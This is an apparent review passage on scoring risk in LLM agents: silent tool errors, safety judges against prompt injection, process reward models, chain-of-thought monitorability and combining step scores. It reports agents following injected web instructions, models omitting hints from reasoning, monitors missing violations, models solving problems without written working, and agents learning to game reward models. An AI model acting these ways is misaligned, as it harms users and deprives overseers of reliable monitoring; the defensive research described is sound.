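A detector is useful only if its detections change what happens next. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* compares several ways to respond to a detection. After a warning alone, agents gave wrong answers 70.1% of the time. Adding a short prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" cut this to 18.2%, though the rate ranged from 0% to 59% across models. Withholding the suspect value reduced the rate of wrong answers to 1.7%.

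SilentGuard prevents wrong answers by declining to answer some tasks, and it doesn't recover the right answers. When a quarter of the tool's responses were faulty, it answered 67% of tasks, and 3.3% of its answers were wrong, compared with 24.6% without a guard. It withholds an answer only when it has a trustworthy check. A rule learned from data may be wrong, so for those rules SilentGuard only issues a warning.

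Evidence is mixed on whether telling agents to be careful helps. Yang and colleagues found that instructions to verify outputs made agents less likely to adopt false results from each of the three tools, with little loss of accuracy when the tool was right. Kraishan added a line asking the agent to check each result and saw no change in detection, but tested this on only one pair of models. The SilentGuard experiments may help explain the difference, because the prompt that allowed "cannot be determined" had no effect there unless the agent also received evidence of a problem. An instruction to check is probably most useful when the agent has other information to compare the result with.

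### Combining the model's uncertainty with the tool's

Some tools report their own uncertainty. A diagnostic classifier, for example, may give a probability for each disease. Lymperopoulos and Sarathy (2025), in *Tools in the Loop*, combine this with the model's uncertainty. They write $x$ for the request, $a$ for the tool call, $z$ for the tool's output and $y$ for the final answer. They measure uncertainty as entropy, $H$, which is zero when one outcome is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more outcomes. If the answer depends on the call only through the tool's output, then

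$$H(y \mid x) = H(y \mid z,x) + H(z \mid a) + H(a \mid x) - H(z \mid y,a) - H(a \mid x,y)$$

The three positive terms measure the uncertainty in the answer once the model has seen the tool output, in the output itself, and in the tool call. The two negative terms subtract uncertainty that doesn't affect the answer. For instance, if two diagnoses lead to the same treatment, doubt about which is right doesn't make the treatment uncertain.

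The negative terms are very hard to calculate because they involve all the calls the model could have made. Lymperopoulos and Sarathy therefore propose a shortcut for cases where the answer follows almost directly from the output and also reveals what the output was. $H(z \mid y,a)$ is then close to zero. If the request already determines the call, knowing the answer adds little information about it, so the two terms for the call roughly cancel. This leaves

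$$H(y \mid x) \approx H(y \mid z,x) + H(z \mid a)$$

Suppose a model gives the same answer every time it reads a classifier's output, so the first term is zero. If the classifier gave one of two classes a probability of 90%, the total is 0.47 bits. If it gave each class 50%, the total is 1 bit. A score based only on the model's answers would be zero in both cases.

The researchers tested this on questions about flower species and diabetes treatment, using semantic entropy for the model's part. The table gives the AUROC of each score.

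| Task and model | Model's answers only | Tool only | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, Llama 3 8B | 0.615 | 0.806 | 0.845 |
| Flowers, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.642 | 0.692 | 0.752 |
| Flowers, Mistral 7B | 0.667 | 0.753 | 0.786 |
| Diabetes, Llama 3 8B | 0.663 | 0.642 | 0.791 |
| Diabetes, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.515 | 0.664 | 0.675 |
| Diabetes, Mistral 7B | 0.516 | 0.781 | 0.782 |

The sum performs best in every row, although for Mistral on the diabetes questions, nearly all of that performance comes from the tool's uncertainty. In a small retrieval experiment that used the retriever's spread over documents in place of the tool's uncertainty, the gains were smaller and less consistent.

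These conditions are favorable because the "classifier" was a lookup table whose stated uncertainty was a reliable guide to its errors. It chose at random for half the questions and strongly favored the correct class for the rest. Most tools state no uncertainty. A calculator that returns a wrong value of 0.152 without warning has an entropy of zero, so the sum would miss the error. Lymperopoulos and Sarathy also expect the shortcut to get worse over several rounds of tool calls, as early errors accumulate.

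### How tools change confidence in the answer

Using a tool can make a model more or less confident in its final answer, depending on the tool. Xuan and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-3B without tools, with a prompt to use them, and after training to use them. They averaged the model's stated confidence on questions it got wrong under all three conditions. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, confidence in these wrong answers rose from 0.879 without tools to 0.948 after training with search. On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, it fell from 0.968 to 0.868 after training with a code interpreter.

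The proposed explanation is that code often fails visibly, for example with a syntax error, whereas a search nearly always returns something. This fits the finding that agents react far more to explicit errors than to wrong content. The code interpreter reduced overconfidence but left it severe, with an average confidence of 0.868 in wrong answers.

The experiments in this work measured only confidence in the final answer. They therefore don't establish that confidence in calling a tool and confidence in the final answer can be miscalibrated in different directions, although Lin and colleagues cite the work for that claim. This doesn't affect the case for separate thresholds, which is based on the different consequences of the two mistakes.

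Training can reduce the overconfidence. Xuan and colleagues rewarded correct answers more when the model was confident, and penalized wrong answers by the square of the stated confidence. On a set of factual questions outside the training data, the average gap between the 3B model's confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.610 to 0.192, while accuracy rose from 34.8% to 36.6%. They tested only models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, and much larger ones may behave differently.

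### Scoring whether an action is safe

Whether a tool's output is correct and whether an action is safe need separate scores. If the calculator returns 0.152, the output is wrong, but the call harms nobody. If the agent follows hidden instructions on a web page and emails Harrow's unpublished accounts to a stranger, the action is harmful even though every figure in the email may be correct. A safety score has to be ready before the action runs, because the agent can't take back an email, but an output can be scored only after the tool returns it.

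*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces a safety judge called TS-Guard. It reads the request, the earlier steps, the available tools and the proposed call. It then writes a short analysis and makes three judgments: whether the request is harmful, whether the call is linked to a prompt injection (instructions an attacker has planted in the agent's input), and whether the call is safe, controversial or unsafe. The researchers trained it from Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning on 2,193 labeled steps, deducting a third of the reward for each wrong judgment.

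They tested TS-Guard on 7,188 other steps from three sources. With controversial steps counted as unsafe, its F1 score, which here accounts for both missed unsafe actions and false alarms, was between 86 and 95. GPT-4o, now an old model, scored between 57 and 85.

This ranking depends on how controversial steps are counted. When the researchers counted them as safe, GPT-4o beat TS-Guard on two of the three sources. One of these, AgentDojo, has no controversial labels, so the scores there changed only because of the models' own controversial ratings. GPT-4o's F1 there rose from 57 to 79, because many of its false alarms were only controversial ratings, while TS-Guard's fell from 86 to 68. TS-Guard caught 53% of unsafe actions, down from 89%, because it had rated more than a third of them controversial. An operator who blocks only calls rated unsafe would let those through.

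A guard that finds an unsafe call can stop the run, or it can explain the problem and let the agent try something else. Mou and colleagues call their feedback method TS-Flow. With GPT-4o as the agent on AgentDojo and no guard, attacks succeeded 56.2% of the time and the agent completed 26.9% of users' tasks. Stopping the run cut successful attacks to 1.0% but also cut completed tasks to 20.8%. Feedback cut successful attacks to 1.2% and raised completed tasks to 42.8%, apparently because the agent returned to the user's request instead of pursuing the attacker's. With Qwen2.5-14B as the agent, successful attacks also became rare, but task completion barely changed.

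TS-Guard's explanation, as well as its rating, helps the agent resist attacks. In another test with Qwen2.5-14B, attacks succeeded 7.0% of the time when the agent received TS-Guard's full output and 26.0% when it received only the safety rating.

*AgentDoG* (2026) instead diagnoses the risks and root causes in an agent's run as a whole. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) also judges entire runs. A step-level model called AgentDoG-Step later appeared on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. It seems to be an earlier release of the model that Zheng, Li and colleagues describe in *StepGuard* (2026), since the two share a base model, training method and prompts.

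To generate training data for their judge, Zheng and colleagues first simulated a run with one designated unsafe action. They kept everything before that action and generated two safe continuations, one in which the agent refuses and one in which it detects the risk and continues safely. They also generated a harmless run with the same tools, so that the judge would not learn to treat the tools themselves as suspicious. Each action has a safe or unsafe label, and automatic checks filter out poor examples. The training set has 3,000 examples for fine-tuning and 4,000 for reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning gives extra weight to whichever class the judge currently gets wrong more often.

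| Judge | Accuracy on single steps | Accuracy on whole runs |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG (4B version) | 52.5% | 74.1% |
| TS-Guard | 84.0% | 71.5% |
| StepGuard | 84.8% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.3% | 83.0% |

The original AgentDoG does poorly on single steps, so an operator can't assume that a model that judges finished runs well will work as a live monitor. Its main fault seems to be mistaking safe examples for unsafe ones. In an error analysis by Zheng and colleagues, it correctly classified 98.8% of unsafe examples but only 26.5% of safe ones.

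StepGuard cut the average attack success rate by 77.3% when used as a live guard on two prompt injection benchmarks, while the share of completed tasks fell by 2.8 percentage points. On AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests, it lowered the score for malicious behavior from 22.8 to 3.4 but was much more disruptive, with completion of harmless tasks falling from 70.9% to 52.8%. Zheng and colleagues say their tests don't fully cover attackers who adapt to the guard.

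StepGuard reports the source of a risk separately from its verdict, because an agent can encounter an attack and still handle it safely. According to its model card on Hugging Face, the possible sources include misinformation and corrupted tool feedback, so it may sometimes detect a bad output from an earlier step. However, its benchmarks test whether actions are safe, so a run of harmless calls to a broken calculator would rightly pass. An operator who cares about both safe actions and correct outputs needs a separate score for the outputs, with its own audited labels and threshold.

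## How can intermediate reasoning be scored for risk?

Between tool calls, the agent reasons about what it has found. In the Harrow run, it has to pick the row for operating costs, match each figure to its year, and divide the increase by the 2024 figure. A mistake in these steps produces no error message and can happen even when every tool works correctly. Most of the wrong values that passed Nandula's checks came from mistakes of this kind.

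Researchers score reasoning in six main ways, which need different kinds of access and different amounts of computation.

| Score | What it uses | Access needed | Extra cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | How predictable the model found its own words | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| Stated confidence | A number the model writes beside the step | Text only | A few words |
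| Agreement across samples | Several versions of the same step | Text only | Several generations instead of one |
| Probe | The model's internal activations | Model internals, and labeled steps for training | Almost none |
| Judge model | The request, the earlier steps and the new step | Text only | One call to another model |
| Process reward model | Much the same as a judge | Text, and labeled steps for training | One call to the trained model |

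*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) argues that stated confidence is the only practical option for agents built on commercial services. Most providers hide token probabilities and internal activations, and sampling every step many times is slow and expensive. This seems too strict, because an operator can limit repeated sampling to the steps that matter most, such as the choice of figures, and a judge model needs only text.

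### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each one. The length-normalized log-likelihood of a step is the average log probability of its tokens:

$$\ell(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

Here $x$ is everything the model has read, $y_i$ is the $i$-th token of the step and $L$ is the number of tokens. The negative, $-\ell$, can serve as a risk score, and $e^{-\ell}$ is the perplexity. Without the division by $L$, long steps would look risky just for being long. If each token has a probability of 98%, the joint probability is 92% for a step of four tokens and 45% for a step of forty.

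The average can still mislead, because a model's uncertainty may be about wording rather than meaning. Suppose the agent is about to write a four-token sentence saying how much Harrow's costs rose. In one case, the model gives 12.5% a probability of 1, but the first word is equally likely to be "Costs", "Expenses" or "Spending". The first word then has a probability of 1/3 and the other three tokens have a probability of 1, so $-\ell = -\log(1/3)/4 = 0.27$. In another case, the wording is fixed, but the model gives 12.5% a probability of 0.6 and 11.1% a probability of 0.4. If it writes 12.5%, $-\ell = -\log(0.6)/4 = 0.13$. The first case gets about twice the risk score of the second, even though the figure is uncertain only in the second.

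Averaging can also hide a doubtful figure in a long step. If the same 0.6 appears among 39 certain tokens, $-\ell$ falls to 0.013. An operator with access to token probabilities would do better to look at the probabilities for the figures themselves. Some of the methods Lin and colleagues review similarly give more weight to the tokens that matter most for the meaning.

Token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, can also be high when the choice of wording is harmless. In the example, it is 1.58 bits at the harmless choice of first word and 0.97 bits at the choice between two figures.

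The operator can avoid the problem by instead showing the model its proposed answer, asking whether it is true, and reading off the probability the model assigns to the word "True". Lin and colleagues review work from 2022 in which this probability was better calibrated in larger models.

### Agreement across samples

Semantic entropy avoids the trouble with wording because it groups samples by meaning. If $p(C)$ is the total probability of the outputs in group $C$, then

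$$SE = -\sum_{C} p(C) \log p(C)$$

When token probabilities are unavailable, the share of samples in each group can serve as an estimate of $p(C)$. In the Harrow example, the three wordings of 12.5% fall into one group, so the semantic entropy is zero. The choice between 12.5% and 11.1% gives 0.97 bits, so it correctly scores higher than the difference in wording.

Scoring each step by sampling takes a lot of computation. A typical setup generates about ten samples per step and uses an entailment model to decide which ones match. Ten samples form 45 pairs, and checking each pair in both directions takes up to 90 calls. A 20-step run therefore needs about 200 generations and as many as 1,800 entailment calls.

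Grouping works less well when the step is an action. Lin and colleagues point out that two different database queries may return the same result, while two identical calls may return different results if the environment has changed in between. An entailment model therefore can't determine from the text alone whether two actions are equivalent. If the actions only read data, the operator can run them all and compare the results, but can't do the same with an action like sending an email.

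As with retrieval, agreement can't reveal a mistake that every sample shares, such as a figure that all ten take from the wrong column.

### Stated confidence

The operator can ask the agent to write a confidence between 0 and 1 next to each step. According to Lin and colleagues, models tend to give high, round numbers, and the numbers change with the wording of the prompt. The score may also reflect what the model expects its reader to want. To score an action, the agent has to judge its own reasoning and also predict how the environment will respond, which its training may not have prepared it to do. For instance, it may be confident in a plan to read both of Harrow's figures from last year's report, even though the report contains only one. In the researchers' experiments, stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

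A single number also can't show why an agent is unsure. The task may be hard, or the user may have left something out, such as which two years to compare. Matsnev therefore asks the agent for two numbers, one for its confidence that its action helps to complete the task and one for how incomplete it estimates the request to be. If the second number reaches a threshold, the system asks the user for clarification instead of acting.

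To test this, Matsnev altered two benchmarks so that half of the tasks lacked a necessary detail. On simulated household tasks, the F1 score for asking at the right times, averaged over five models, was 73% higher when the agent rated the two kinds of doubt separately than when it gave a single confidence number. It was 36% higher than when the agent gave a single number but could also read its earlier ones. Separating the two kinds of doubt clearly helps an agent notice vague requests, but that doesn't mean either number is good at finding wrong steps.

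### Probes

A probe can score reasoning as well as tool choice, using the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while writing. In the simplest form, the score is

$$S_t = \sigma(w \cdot a_t + b)$$

where $a_t$ is the list of activations at step $t$, the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from training on labeled steps, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. This takes so little computation that an operator can run it at every step, and one project has used probes to stop runs that seem likely to fail.

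Several studies from before 2025 found that activations contain information about errors that doesn't appear in the output. Activations can show the type of error, or that a question has no answer, before the model writes anything. Lin and colleagues also describe probes that predict semantic entropy from a single pass, which would replace the ten samples. However, a probe is fitted to one model's activations, so an operator who switches models has to train a new probe.

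### Judge models

A judge like TS-Guard or StepGuard can assess reasoning as well as safety, for example by checking whether the agent divided by the right figure. Such a judge works with any agent whose text the operator can see.

If the judge rereads the whole run at each step, the number of tokens it processes grows quickly with the length of the run. For a run of 50 steps with 500 tokens each, the agent's record is 25,000 tokens long, but the judge processes about 640,000 tokens in total. Giving the judge only the last few steps reduces this total, but it may then fail to detect that a figure in step 40 contradicts one in step 3.

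Using the agent's own model as the judge is convenient but risky. Lin and colleagues review work in which models often failed to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and were better at fixing an error once told where it was than at finding it. A model may also keep supporting an earlier false claim that it would label false if given the claim alone. This suggests giving the judge a claim and its evidence without the argument that led to it. For Harrow, the judge would get the cost table and the expression sent to the calculator, but not the agent's explanation of why the expression is right.

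### Process reward models and their labels

A process reward model is a verifier trained to score every step, whereas an outcome reward model scores only the complete answer. Developers mainly use these scores to train agents or to choose between possible next steps, but one minus the score can also serve as a risk score.

Two recent textbooks define the score differently. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it is the probability that the current step is correct. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it is the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the steps so far. If $h_t$ is the request and everything up to step $t$, $F_t = 1$ means that the step failed and $V = 1$ means that the final answer is wrong, the two definitions are

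$$r_t^{\text{step}} = P(F_t = 0 \mid h_t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad r_t^{\text{answer}} = P(V = 0 \mid h_t)$$

What a step-scoring model learns to measure depends on how its developers labeled the steps. One way is to have people mark each step as right or wrong, as OpenAI did for PRM800K, its dataset of mathematical solutions. Early work with such labels made process reward models popular for mathematics. Human labels are expensive, and they depend on the labeling convention.

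The other common way needs no human reader. The developers stop the run after step $t$, let the agent finish it $N$ times from that point, and count the $m$ continuations that end in a correct answer. The label for the step is $m/N$. This measures whether the run can still succeed, which isn't the same as whether the step was correct. Suppose the developers did this with ten continuations from three different versions of the Harrow run:

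| Latest step | Human mark | Continuations with a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent estimates 12.9% in its head, before using the calculator | Wrong | 8 of 10 |
| Agent notices that Harrow restated its 2024 costs, but can't find the new figure | Correct | 2 of 10 |
| Agent fills in a missing 2025 figure from memory and happens to be right | Unsupported | 10 of 10 |

The wrong estimate gets 0.8 because the agent usually corrects it later. The correct observation gets 0.2 because the agent is in a difficult position. The invented figure gets a perfect score because every continuation leads to 12.5%. Labels from continuations therefore suit the final-answer definition of failure, while human marks can also be used for the whole-run definition. A model trained on continuations would do little to protect an analyst who needs a source for every figure.

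These labels also depend on the agent that produced the continuations. A stronger agent recovers from more mistakes, so the correct label for the same step can be 0.8 for one agent and 0.95 for another. The labels also vary by chance. If the true success rate is 80%, a label based on ten continuations has a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

Continuations are also harder to produce for agents than for mathematics. Labeling a 20-step run with ten continuations per step takes about 1,900 further steps if the continued runs are no longer than the original. Each continuation of a step has to start from exactly the same environment state, and the agent can't repeat actions such as refunds on real customers. Developers therefore need a simulated environment, which may differ from the one where the agent will work.

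Another way to label a step is to compare it with a reference run. *PRO-CUA* (2026), which trains agents that operate a computer, notes that such labels are available only for states from successful runs and may penalize valid alternatives. For example, an agent that took Harrow's two figures from two separate reports could lose credit because the reference run used one table.

### Process reward models for tool-using agents

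In mathematics, a step is usually a line of text that a reader can check on its own. An agent's step also includes an action and its result. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), which covers data-analysis agents, scores the reasoning, action and result together. The scoring model can therefore detect when the agent's reasoning doesn't match what the tool returned, but a low score doesn't show which part is at fault.

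An agent can also carry out a useless action correctly. In the Harrow run, for example, it might open the note on leases, which has nothing to do with the question. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) therefore considers both whether the agent carried out an action correctly and what the action contributed. It divides the run into groups of actions that serve the same subgoal, then scores both the actions and the groups.

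AgentPRM, a process reward model that *Choosing Before Acting* (2026) uses as a baseline, models both "promise" and "progress". Promise is roughly how likely a run is to succeed from its current state, and progress is roughly how far a step has advanced the run. Progress can be measured simply as the change in the chance of success, $r_t^{\text{answer}} - r_{t-1}^{\text{answer}}$. A sharp fall can help locate a harmful step. However, if three in ten continuations would have succeeded before the agent invented Harrow's 2025 figure and all ten succeed afterwards, the invention scores 0.7 for progress.

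*ToolPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark for process reward models in tool-using agents, argues that a reward at the end of a long run often provides too little guidance for choosing individual actions. Accurate step scores matter even more in live use than in training. *PRO-CUA* explains that training dilutes a wrong score by averaging over many steps and samples, but when a score is used to pick the next action, one mistake can decide what the agent does. A wrong score from a live monitor can similarly stop a good run or let a bad step through.

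A process reward model can be useful without being calibrated, because choosing between actions requires only that the better action get the higher score. Lin and colleagues note that researchers rarely check the calibration of the similar self-evaluation scores that agents use when searching for a plan. An operator who wants to read the scores as probabilities should first compare scores with outcomes on past runs of the same agent. The comparison has to use the outcome the operator wants to predict, since a score can predict correct answers well but be a poor guide to whether each step was sound.

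Training an agent on a score can make that score less trustworthy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that if the reward model rewards steps that merely look plausible, the agent may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. It is safer to monitor an agent with a score that was not used to train it.

### What written reasoning can and cannot show

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. This text can contain evidence that the actions don't. If the agent writes that the page has no 2025 figure and that it will use one from memory, a judge can flag the problem before the calculator runs. The calculator call looks the same whether the figure came from the page or from memory. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring the chain of thought for misbehavior can be far more effective than monitoring actions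 and outputs alone.

Seeing an agent's reasoning can also make a judge less accurate. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), described in Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations by GPT-6 Astra in a simulated security task. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the number of cases or explain the difference. Perhaps the reasoning made the violations look justified. The test covered deliberate violations rather than honest mistakes, but an operator should still compare a judge's results with and without the reasoning before relying on the judge.

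*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes what steps a model took from why it gave its answer. The written reasoning may show that the agent divided by 412.0 without showing why it chose that figure. In an Anthropic experiment from April 2025, also described by Exame, researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old. Later work by Zaman and Srivastava also suggests that these figures understate how faithful the reasoning is, because a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them.

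An operator may not see the reasoning at all. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that, as of May 2026, OpenAI returned summaries rather than the original reasoning. Anthropic offered full or summarized text in some modes, but several of its models left the reasoning out by default. A judge that reads a summary can miss errors the summary omits.

Even the full text of a model's reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how it reached its answer, because models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out the steps. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) tracks this change. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without written working. For models tested earlier, the limit was about 6 minutes. *What affects chain-of-thought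 monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, links this ability to lower perplexity after the first stage of training and to some changes in model architecture. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) compiles more evidence of the link with perplexity. Developers pursue lower perplexity to make models more capable, so the trend will probably continue.

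When a model doesn't write out all its reasoning, every score that depends on the reasoning text becomes weaker, including token probabilities, agreement among sampled explanations, and the verdicts of judges and process reward models. A low risk score may mean only that nothing in the written part looked wrong. Steps also become harder for people to label, because one written step can stand for several unwritten ones. Stated confidence doesn't require written reasoning, but it was already a weak signal. Probes don't depend on the text either, but operators should retest any probe trained on data from models that wrote out more of their work.

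Scores based on actions and results remain useful whether or not the agent writes down how it reached its answer. A verifier can compare Harrow's two figures with the annual report, and a judge can compare the calculator expression with the request. Sampled runs can give different percentages, and developers can count how many continuations end correctly. A second calculation of 463.5 / 412.0 − 1 still gives 12.5%.

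## How are step scores combined into one score for the run?

An operator usually has to accept or reject a whole run, so the separate scores for documents, tool calls and reasoning have to become one number. Suppose that in the Harrow run the search has a risk score of 0.10, the calculation 0.20 and the writing of the answer 0.05. If $S_j$ is the score of step $j$, three simple ways to combine the scores are the maximum, the weighted average and a formula called the noisy-or:

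$$S_{\max} = \max_j S_j \qquad S_{\text{avg}} = \sum_j w_j S_j \qquad S_{\text{or}} = 1 - \prod_j (1 - S_j)$$

The weights $w_j$ are zero or more and add up to 1. The noisy-or treats each score as a probability of failure and assumes the failures are independent. It multiplies the steps' chances of success to get the chance that nothing goes wrong, then subtracts that from 1. For the Harrow run, this gives $1 - 0.90 \times 0.80 \times 0.95 = 0.316$.

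| Rule | Harrow run | Thirty steps at 0.02 | One step at 0.90, 29 at 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Average, equal weights | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Noisy-or | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.94 |

The average can hide one very bad step in a long run. The maximum exposes that step but ignores how many others look doubtful. The noisy-or takes every step into account, so long runs can look risky because of their length alone. That is reasonable if each step has a 2% chance of failing. But if the true chance is 0.5% and the verifier never gives a score below 0.02, the noisy-or for thirty steps is at least 0.45 when it should be 0.14.

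The noisy-or is at least as large as the largest step score and at most the sum of the scores. The lower bound holds because every factor $1 - S_j$ is between 0 and 1, so the product can't exceed the smallest factor. The upper bound holds for two steps because the noisy-or is $S_1 + S_2 - S_1 S_2$, which is at most $S_1 + S_2$, and the same argument applies to each added step. For the Harrow run, the bounds are 0.20 and 0.35.

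If each score is the step's true failure probability, the chance that at least one step fails lies between the highest score and the sum of the scores, however the steps affect each other. It equals the highest score if the other steps fail only when the riskiest step also fails, and the sum if no two steps fail in the same run. For thirty steps that each score 0.02, the range is 0.02 to 0.60.

### Why calibrated steps need not give a calibrated run

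Lin and colleagues prove by example that perfectly calibrated step scores can still combine into a wrong score for the run. An agent takes two steps, which both succeed if a fair coin lands heads and both fail if it lands tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so a score of 1/2 for each is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying the scores gives a 1/4 chance that both steps succeed, but the true chance is 1/2.

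In the second version, the first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails. The step scores are still 1/2 and calibrated, and their product is still 1/4, but the run never succeeds. No formula that uses only the step scores can be right in both versions, because the scores are the same in both.

What differs is the correlation between the steps. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the steps' probabilities of success and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two successes, then

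$$P(\text{both succeed}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\, s_1 s_2$$

where $s_j = \sqrt{p_j(1-p_j)}$ is the standard deviation of step $j$'s outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure.

In the coin example, the second term is $\rho/4$, so the result is 1/2 when $\rho = 1$ and 0 when $\rho = -1$. For the search and calculation in the Harrow run, the result is 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72 if the steps are independent. If $\rho$ is 0.5, perhaps because a wrong page usually leads to a wrong calculation, the result is 0.78. Positively correlated failures tend to occur in the same runs, so fewer runs contain a failure and the noisy-or overstates the risk.

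With more than two steps, the correlations between pairs no longer determine the answer, but survival probabilities do. Let $q_j$ be the probability that step $j$ succeeds given that every earlier step succeeded. Then

$$P(\text{no step fails}) = q_1 q_2 \cdots q_T$$

This is exact no matter how the steps depend on each other. In the first coin example, success at step 1 means the coin landed heads, so $q_2 = 1$ and the product is 1/2. In the second, $q_2 = 0$ and the product is 0. A noisy-or with step scores $1 - q_j$ would therefore also be exact.

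Survival probabilities are hard to estimate because the data for $q_j$ come only from runs with no error before step $j$. If 5% of the surviving runs fail at each step, only about 226 of 1,000 runs are left for estimating $q_{30}$. A live monitor also can't confirm that the current run has been error-free so far, since an earlier error may not show in the record.

Lin and colleagues measured the effect of correlation on ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, with a limit of 50 steps per run. A planner built into the benchmark calculates how many actions remain before the goal, and a step counted as correct if it didn't increase that number. Over 512 runs by the small open model Qwen3.5-9B, the product of the success rates for the first 20 steps was 0.490, but the actual chance of no error in those steps was 0.622. Over 50 steps, the product was 0.139 and the actual chance 0.274.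 A noisy-or with exactly the right risk for each step would therefore have estimated an 86% chance of an error over 50 steps, when the actual chance was 73%.

Part of this correlation exists because some games are harder than others, so the researchers also compared repeated runs of the same game. In that comparison, the correlation between a step's success and an error-free run up to that point was only 0.035, but it rose to 0.395 under a stricter label that required progress towards the goal. Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear correlation under the first label and a correlation of 0.265 under the stricter one. The size of the noisy-or's error therefore depends on what counts as a wrong step.

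Miscalibrated step scores can distort the combined score more than correlation between steps does. In another experiment, Lin and colleagues chained four unrelated questions and multiplied the model's stated confidence in each answer. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for whole chains. In the one condition with a measurable correlation, overconfidence in the separate answers shifted the estimate by 0.468, while correlation shifted it by 0.048. A model trained on other chains to combine the same confidences removed most of the error.

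These errors matter most if someone will read 0.316 as a 31.6% chance of failure, because an accept threshold set from past runs works as long as the scores rank runs well by risk.

### When the agent repairs its errors

The product rule also assumes that one failed step is enough to fail the run. Lin and colleagues point out that this is untrue of agents that retry a failed tool call, search again or change their plan. For such agents, the product rule, like the $0.99^T$ formula, can greatly overstate the risk under the final-answer definition. If an agent takes thirty steps, each with a 2% risk of error, and repairs half of its errors, the chance of an unrepaired error is $1 - 0.99^{30}$, or 26%, while the product rule gives 45%.

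On ALFWorld, agents often repaired the damage but still failed. After the first error, the number of actions needed to reach the goal returned to its earlier level in about 60% of the affected runs, but only 10% of Qwen's affected runs and 8% of Llama's succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the agents using up their limited steps undoing the damage. Repair probably helps more where it takes few steps, as when the Harrow agent can redo a calculation in one step.

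Researchers could build repair into the step label by counting a step as successful if the run can still succeed afterwards. A run then succeeds exactly when all its steps do, and the second coin example no longer works, because a first step that makes failure certain now counts as a failure. But nobody can observe this label while the agent is running. Estimating it amounts to predicting how the run will end, which developers can approximate by sampling continuations, as they do for process reward models.

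### Checking calibration during the run

Another option is to skip the step labels and have the agent estimate, at every step, its chance of completing the whole task. These forecasts can be compared with how the runs ended, whether or not the agent repaired errors along the way. Lin and colleagues propose a measure for this called trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error, or TC-ECE. They treat selected points in each past run as checkpoints (every step, in their experiments), sort the forecasts into bins such as 0.8 to 0.9, and calculate

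$$\text{TC-ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\lvert \bar{y}_m - \bar{r}_m \rvert$$

$n_m$ is the number of checkpoints in bin $m$, $n$ is the total number of checkpoints, $\bar{r}_m$ is the average forecast in the bin, and $\bar{y}_m$ is the share of its checkpoints that belong to successful runs. For example, suppose one bin holds 60 of 100 checkpoints and has an average forecast of 0.9 and a success rate of 0.7. A second bin holds the other 40, and its average forecast and success rate are both 0.5. The TC-ECE is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

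The researchers compared three forecasts: the agent's stated chance of success, the running product of its step confidences (one minus the noisy-or), and a baseline that used only the step number. Each table cell gives the TC-ECE (lower is better), then the AUROC.

| Agent and task | Stated chance of success | Product of step confidences | Step number only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.125 / 0.591 | 0.084 / 0.630 | 0.046 / 0.562 |
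| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.209 / 0.533 | 0.193 / 0.732 | 0.021 / 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.650 / 0.293 | 0.093 / 0.662 | 0.009 / 0.768 |

On ALFWorld, the step number beat the agent's own forecast on both measures. Failing runs tend to continue to the 50-step limit while successful ones finish early, so a high step number is a sign of failure. Llama's forecasts were worse than guessing because they tended to be higher in runs that failed. On HotpotQA, where runs had at most six steps, the differences between the step number and the agent's forecast were too small to be conclusive. When Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the same questions, the step number ranked runs no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.495. Gemini's stated forecast and its product of confidences both ranked runs better than the step number did, but were far worse calibrated.

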